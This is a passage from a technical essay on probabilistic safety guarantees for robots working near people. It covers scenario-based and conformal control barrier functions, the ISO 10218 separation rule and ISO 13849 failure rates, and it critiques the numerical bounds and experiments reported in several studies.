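do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, in *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions*, limit how often violations happen. At every control step, their planner draws m disturbance scenarios and requires its first input to satisfy a known barrier condition in all of them. If m ≥ ρ/ε − 1, the expected fraction of steps with a violation is at most ε. Here ρ counts the directions in the input space that the safety constraints restrict.

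The formula follows from the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Of the m + 1 disturbances (the m sampled ones and the real one), there are at most ρ whose removal would change the optimal input. The real disturbance can cause a violation only if it is one of these, and the probability of that is at most ρ/(m + 1).

In a simulation of four drones that swap positions, ρ is 6, so 119 scenarios give ε = 0.05. For a robot near a person, this is a weak guarantee. Over 1,000 steps it allows an average of 50 violations, or one second in total at 50 steps per second. The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so ε = 10⁻⁵ would limit that chance to 1% over the same 1,000 steps. That requires 599,999 scenarios at every step.

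The theorem also assumes that a feasible input always exists, that the dynamics are linear for each disturbance and that the constraints are convex. A neural barrier is generally not convex. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) gives sample counts for the convex and nonconvex cases, imposing the condition on every sampled path at every predicted step. For a 1% risk over a 30-step task with two inputs, a one-step horizon and β = 10⁻⁶, the convex formula requires about 95,000 samples. The nonconvex formula requires more than 400 million, which the planner would have to draw at every control step.

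In their own convex example, Airaldi and colleagues used 32 samples and softened the constraints with slack variables. At β = 10⁻⁶, the convex formula gives a violation level of 0.99 for 32 samples. The controller worked well, with an observed violation rate of about 0.1%, but the theorem's bound is too loose to account for this. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use their formula to choose the number of samples.

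### When the solver runs out of time

These theorems apply to the solution of an optimisation problem, which the solver may not have reached when its time runs out. Many solvers produce intermediate plans that violate the constraints before they reach one that satisfies them. If the controller stops such a solver early and applies its current plan, the barrier condition may fail even if ĥ and the model are perfect. A mean solution time, such as Urrea-Onate's 16.2 ms, does not show that the solver always finishes in time.

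In Didier and colleagues' driving example, the control step is 50 ms. The exact predictive filter took 176.5 ms on average and 72.5 ms at best, so it missed the deadline at every tested state. With the network, the average was 3 to 5 ms, depending on the version. Airaldi and colleagues cut the solution time by almost two orders of magnitude. Their controller plans one step ahead instead of 12 and uses a learned cost function to represent the remaining steps.

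A sampling planner can stop early more safely, because it checks each sequence separately. Once one sequence has passed, the controller can apply it even if a better one exists. But PECTS can fail up to five times before it starts the recovery search, so its search can take longest when the robot is already in danger. Kaypak and colleagues do not report solution times.

The controller therefore needs an input ready before each search begins. The braking robot can brake. Other robots can use the second input of the previous plan, but only if the planner imposed the barrier condition at the second step as well as the first. The planner checked that condition at the predicted state, and noise has since moved the robot slightly. For the unicycle, a deviation of 0.0013 can reduce the slack in the barrier condition by about 0.0026, so the second step needs at least that much slack in addition to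 the allowance for model error.

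## What changes when a person shares the workspace?

A person's movements depend on what the robot does, unlike sensor noise. A worker may step closer when the arm slows down and jump back when it swings out suddenly. An engineer who records people beside a slow prototype and then speeds the robot up has changed the behaviour the recordings were supposed to represent. Workers also differ from one another, and their behaviour changes with practice. An operator who kept a metre away in the first week may, by the tenth week, reach in before the arm has stopped.

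Because of these differences, a large data set can contain few independent samples. Suppose an engineer records 20 people for 50,000 control steps each and ranks the million prediction errors to set a conformal margin. For predicting a new person's errors, the engineer has only 20 independent samples, one per person. Even if the margin covers the largest error from all 20, the 21st person's error may exceed it with a probability of up to 1/21, or 4.8%, however long the recordings were. A 99% guarantee of this kind needs at least 99 people, and it still assumes that the next person resembles them and faces a robot that moves in the same way.

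Gonzales and colleagues point to two further difficulties. People may do one of several distinct things, and their choice depends on what has happened so far. Suppose a pedestrian who meets the robot head-on is equally likely to pass 0.5 m to the left or right. A forecast of the average position puts the pedestrian straight ahead and is wrong by 0.5 m every time.

### A margin for human unpredictability

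The next value of the barrier h depends on the person's action as well as the robot's. Gonzales and colleagues therefore write the continuous-time barrier condition in terms of both actions, as B ≥ 0, where B is the rate of change of h plus an increasing function of h, less an allowance for the time between control steps. The person's next action is unknown, so the robot computes a prediction B̂ using an action drawn from a model of human behaviour. The safety filter requires B̂ ≥ λ, where the margin λ has to cover the prediction error.

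Conformal risk control sets the margin λ by limiting the average of a loss, here max(0, |B − B̂| − λ), the amount by which the error exceeds the margin. Neighbouring steps depend on each other, so the method gives each calibration error a weight that shrinks by a factor ρ with age. It picks the smallest λ for which the weighted average loss, plus a finite-sample correction, is at most α. The expected loss at a new step is then at most α + Δ, where Δ measures how far the new step's distribution has drifted from the calibration data. The paper says Δ is hard to compute but probably small if behaviour changes gradually.

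The weights limit how quickly the calibration can discount old behaviour. They add up to less than ρ/(1 − ρ), however many errors the engineer collects, and the correction for the finite sample is the largest possible loss divided by one more than that sum. If the largest loss is 1 and α is 0.01, ρ must be above 0.99, so the calibration draws on the equivalent of at least about 100 recent errors. The paper says its method doesn't need the largest loss in practice, but its formula for λ includes it.

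A limit on the average loss becomes a probability through Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level A with probability at most its average divided by A. For any chosen p,

P(|B − B̂| > λ + (α + Δ)/p) ≤ p.

If the filter requires B̂ ≥ λ + (α + Δ)/p, a robot that is safe now stays safe until the next control step with probability at least 1 − p. The theorem assumes that the inputs and prediction error are bounded and that the dynamics and barrier are Lipschitz. It also assumes that some input satisfies the stricter condition.

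The added term, (α + Δ)/p, is large. Gonzales and colleagues use α = 0.01 and aim for 99% safety, so the term is at least 0.01/0.01 = 1. Their barrier is the squared distance to the person minus 1 m², so if the robot and the person both stand still, the term alone raises the minimum distance from 1 m to at least 1.41 m. The online algorithm, as written, updates λ and does not include this term. The paper also says that α = 0.01 roughly corresponds to γ = 0.99, where γ is its symbol for p. Read literally, this means the theorem would guarantee safety with a probability of only 1%, so γ is probably a slip for 1 − γ.

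During operation, a small recurrent network predicts λ from the states of the robot and the person, the distance between them, B̂ and the time. This lets the robot keep a wide margin in uncertain encounters and a narrow one in easy ones. However, the conformal guarantee applies to the calibrated values of λ, not to the network's estimates of them. Training minimises squared error, which pulls the estimates towards the average label, so the margin will be too small in some situations.

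The calibration runs are simulated, with human actions drawn from the behaviour model, so λ covers only the variation within that model. If real people do something the model never produces, the calibration cannot detect it. In the crowd experiments, the model is a diffusion network that generates many possible futures. It was trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so at best the simulated people treat the robot as another pedestrian.

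Gonzales and colleagues tested the filter in two simulated settings. In the first, a robot met one person head-on, and the person passed on a random side. They ran this 100 times, with each run lasting 8 seconds, or 80 control steps. In the second, the robot crossed a crowd in five scenarios, with 100 runs per scenario. They compared the adaptive margin with a fixed conformal margin, a standard barrier filter that ignores uncertainty, and MPPI, a planner that samples many possible input sequences.

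| Setting and method | Collisions | Safety violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, standard filter | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| One person, fixed margin | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| One person, adaptive margin | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, standard filter | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, MPPI | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

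With the adaptive margin, the robot's collision rate in the crowd was less than a tenth of its rate with the standard filter, and it still reached the goal in most runs. The fixed margin led to more collisions, perhaps because a robot that rarely reaches its goal spends longer among the pedestrians. But a 3% collision rate is high for a robot among people, since one that crossed such a crowd 100 times a day would hit someone about three times a day.

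The violation figures appear to count runs with at least one violation. With a 1% risk per step, up to 80% of the 80-step runs could contain a violation, so the 15% in the single-person test could be compatible with the target. Gonzales and colleagues nevertheless say that the robot does not quite reach 99%, and they attribute the shortfall to the network that predicts λ. They add that a shift between the offline data and the real encounters would weaken both conformal filters, and that they cannot fully guarantee safety in practice.

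### Choosing a level of risk

In *Safe Human–Robot Collaboration With Risk Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the user set the risk. They treat the person's position as uncertain and require the barrier constraint to hold with probability at least one minus the chosen risk. The controller solves this problem by sampling. They tested it in simulation and on a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm, and measured the trade-off between the chosen risk and the time the task takes.

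Suppose, for example, that the error in the person's position, along the line to the robot, is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Limiting the risk to 10% then requires an extra 6.4 cm of distance, 1% requires 11.6 cm and 0.01% requires 18.6 cm, so a thousandfold reduction in risk adds only 12 cm. If the controller relies on samples and makes no assumption about the distribution, reducing the risk takes more computing time. By the scenario formula, with seven inputs and β = 10⁻⁶, a 1% risk requires 4,164 sampled positions and a 0.01% risk requires more than 416,000. Either way, the samples have to represent where this particular person may be while this robot is moving.

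The UR5e study, *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, deals with uncertainty about the robot instead. Its safety filter sends velocity commands to the arm's built-in controller and requires the decay rate of the arm's tracking error. The method finds the fastest rate that fits the recorded data, measuring the error with a learned Lyapunov function. Noise causes small violations of the decay condition, so the method allows a tolerance of 0.0274 and adds a matching margin to the barrier condition.

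The study's Chernoff bound on failures beyond this tolerance adds √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to the failure rate observed on N test trajectories. With 499 trajectories and β = 0.01, the paper reports a limit of 7.39%. The added term accounts for 6.79 percentage points of this, which implies that three trajectories failed. An exact binomial calculation would give a limit of about 2.0% from the same data.

The safety condition includes the tolerance but not the failure probability, so the assumption behind the margin may still fail on up to 7.39% of trajectories (with 99% confidence). In the robot tests, two wrist joints had to avoid fixed forbidden regions of joint angles. The arm stayed outside these regions at all 20 combinations of settings that respected the learned decay rate, but entered them slightly when the filter ignored that rate and used no tolerance. The tests did not include a person as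 an obstacle, so they provide no evidence about errors in predicting people's movements.

### How factories keep the distance

Industrial robots often use speed and separation monitoring, one of the collaborative modes in the safety standard ISO 10218. The robot slows down or stops so that a person can't reach it while it is moving dangerously. Another mode, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard the robot can push. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual speed limit for the first mode. Rearranged, it requires a separation of at least

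C + v_h·(T + v/a) + v·T + v²/(2a).

Here v is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the robot's reaction time, a is its braking rate, v_h is the person's assumed speed and C is a fixed allowance. The last term is the stopping distance used in the braking robot's barrier function. The v_h term covers the distance a person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes.

With the values in the paper (C = 0.25 m, v_h = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.15 s and a = 2.5 m/s²), a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.48 m of separation from a person. The person's possible approach accounts for 0.88 m of that. The rule doesn't rely on predicting what the person will do, so it remains valid when people differ or change their habits, as long as they move no faster than 1.6 m/s. The drawback is that the robot often stops for someone who is standing still.

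Parma and colleagues replace the assumed speed with measurements. Their barrier function subtracts C from the smallest distance that would occur between the robot and the person if the robot began to stop now. They assume the robot keeps its speed during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate, while the person continues with the measured speed and acceleration. The closest approach can occur only at the start, at the end of the reaction time, at standstill or when the two speeds match, so checking these cases replaces a numerical search.

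The required distance drops from 1.48 m to 0.60 m if the person stands still, and to 1.18 m if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s but is slowing by 2 m/s every second.

They built two controllers on this barrier. One lets the arm swerve freely around the person. The other slows the arm along its path and permits only limited deviations from it. A third controller, the baseline, used the standard speed limit. Each ran a pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds, with the same recorded human movements:

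| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average speed, as a share of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard monitoring | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| New barrier, free swerving | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable |
| New barrier, limited deviation | 789 | 92.9% | 0.81 |

The second controller with the new barrier completed 19 times as many laps as standard monitoring. On a real UR10e arm, its average path error was 1.1 cm, compared with 2.3 cm for the version that swerved freely.

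Accounting for human acceleration explains only part of this gain. The baseline assumes the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, whereas the new barrier uses the measured speed. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a barrier that uses measured speed but ignores acceleration. The simulation also replays recordings, so the simulated person never reacts to the robot. The three performance measures do not include how often the separation became too small.

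The new barrier depends on C to absorb any change in the person's acceleration. The robot in the example takes 0.55 s to react and stop from 1 m/s. In that time, an unexpected acceleration of 1.65 m/s² uses up the whole 0.25 m. A hand that starts from rest and accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 0.45 m, enough to reach the robot before it stops. Measuring the hand 500 times a second doesn't help in this case, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

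In the hardware test, the barrier value was sometimes negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough. Parma and colleagues describe this as potentially hazardous and suggest a larger C, which would lose some of the gain in speed. Their conclusion that the framework mathematically guarantees safety therefore holds only when the person moves as predicted and the arm can respond in time.

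### Failures per hour

Machine-safety standards instead measure dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849 grades a safety function, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close, by the average frequency of these failures. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the range for performance level d as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. The level applies to the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the brake or motor switch.

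The previous edition of ISO 10218 required robots' safety-related control functions to meet level d and use an architecture (category 3) in which a single fault does not disable the function. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the 2025 edition largely abandons this blanket rule. An informative annex in its second part lists the safety functions of a robot application and assigns a level to each. According to IDEC, a maker of safety components, the first part contains binding performance requirements and divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. The Robot Report notes that the revision also incorporates the rules for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document. The European Union published the references to the new edition on 7 September 2026, which makes it a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. A new Machinery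 Regulation, with rules on human–machine collaboration and AI, replaces that directive on 20 January 2027.

Level d is still a useful benchmark, but testing alone cannot realistically show that a robot meets it. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence, a robot must run for ln(20)/10⁻⁶ hours, about 3 million, without a dangerous failure. That would take 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or about four months for a thousand. At the same confidence, Urrea-Onate's 3.6 hours without a violation support an upper limit of only 0.83 violations per hour.

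Engineers calculate the rate from component data instead. Lundteigen's example is a contactor, an electrically operated switch that cuts the power to a saw. If a tenth of these contactors fail dangerously within 2 million operations and the saw's guard opens once a day, the contactor's dangerous failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The engineer can then add the rates of the other components and account for redundancy and automatic fault detection.

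No comparable component data exist for a neural network. A contactor wears out at an unpredictable time, but a network that gives a wrong output for a state will give it every time that state occurs. The standard classes such errors as systematic failures and sets rules for specification, design and testing to prevent them. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, the standard's software section has no specific requirements for AI.

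The guarantees in this field therefore count different things:

| Source | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzales and colleagues | Probability of leaving the safe set in one control step | People behave much as in the calibration runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | Probability that the barrier constraint fails | The samples represent the person's position |
| *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* | Share of trajectories on which a learned condition fails | New trajectories start like the tested ones |
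| Parma and colleagues | No probability: the distance stays above C | The person's acceleration stays constant |
| ISO 13849, level d | Dangerous failures of a safety function per hour | The function is correctly specified and built |

A risk of 1% per step at ten steps a second allows an average of 360 violations an hour. This number can't be compared directly with 10⁻⁶, because a violation in Gonzales and colleagues' experiments does not necessarily injure anyone, while a dangerous failure in ISO 13849 means that the protective equipment would not work when needed. A person can also be injured even if the stop always works, if its designer chose too short a distance.

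The same problem arises with a network's ε. At 50 steps a second, a robot takes 180,000 steps an hour, so an engineer might divide 10⁻⁶ by 180,000 and ask for ε = 5.6 × 10⁻¹² per step. A held-out test of that ε at β = 10⁻⁶ would need about 2.5 trillion clean states. Even then, ε would describe the sampled states, not the ones a person and a robot produce together, and would leave out failures of the camera, computer and brakes.

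### A learned barrier with a separate stop

An engineer can avoid assigning a failure rate to the network by basing the safety claim on a separate protective stop. The learned barrier and the planner determine how the robot moves, while a safety controller with its own sensors measures the separation and stops the arm whenever the conventional rule requires it. Lundteigen explains that when both run on one control system, ISO 13849 requires the designer to show that the other functions cannot block or delay the safety function, even after a fault. Separate processors are one way to achieve this. If ĥ labels a dangerous state as safe, the safety controller still stops the arm, so the error usually only causes a delay.

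Nurbayeva and Rubagotti (2025), in *Safely Imitating Predictive Control Policies for Real-Time Human-Aware Manipulator Motion Planning*, tested a similar arrangement on a UR5 arm. A neural network imitated a model predictive controller, and a filter based on real-time optimisation enforced speed and separation monitoring on the network's output. In their experiments, the network alone violated the separation rule, so the filter was necessary.

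Predicting people's movements can still save time. *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2025) describes a robot that forecasts a worker's pose one second ahead and moves to where the worker's hand will be. The forecasts cut the time for an assembly task by 23.2%. A barrier filter corrects the planner's output, since the planner has only a few milliseconds and its solutions are approximate. But the planner's safe distance has to exceed the largest possible forecasting error, which the paper assumes is bounded. A protective stop that uses the measured distance doesn't need that assumption.

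The conventional stop limits how much the learned layer can help. With the values from the UR10e study, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to stop if a person is within 1.48 m, even if the network predicts with high confidence that the person will stay away. If the learned layer slows the robot to 0.5 m/s in advance, the required distance falls to 0.94 m and the robot can keep working. The robot can also take a path on the far side of the table or do another part of the task first.

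The stop also relies on a model of the robot, and the learned layer must not take the robot outside the conditions that model covers. If a heavy payload reduces the braking rate from 2.5 to 2 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1.69 m of separation from the person instead of 1.48 m. The safety controller therefore has to enforce limits on speed and payload itself.

How often the learned layer triggers the protective stop can also matter. In Lundteigen's example, a contactor's dangerous-failure rate rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if it operates once a minute for 16 hours a day instead of once a day. Without redundancy or fault detection, the higher rate does not meet level d. A stop that uses such a contactor would need a limit on how often the learned layer may trigger it. A PAC test can check that limit with a realistic amount of data. For example, 300 independent runs without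 a stop show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs trigger one, if the people in those runs represent the people who will work there.
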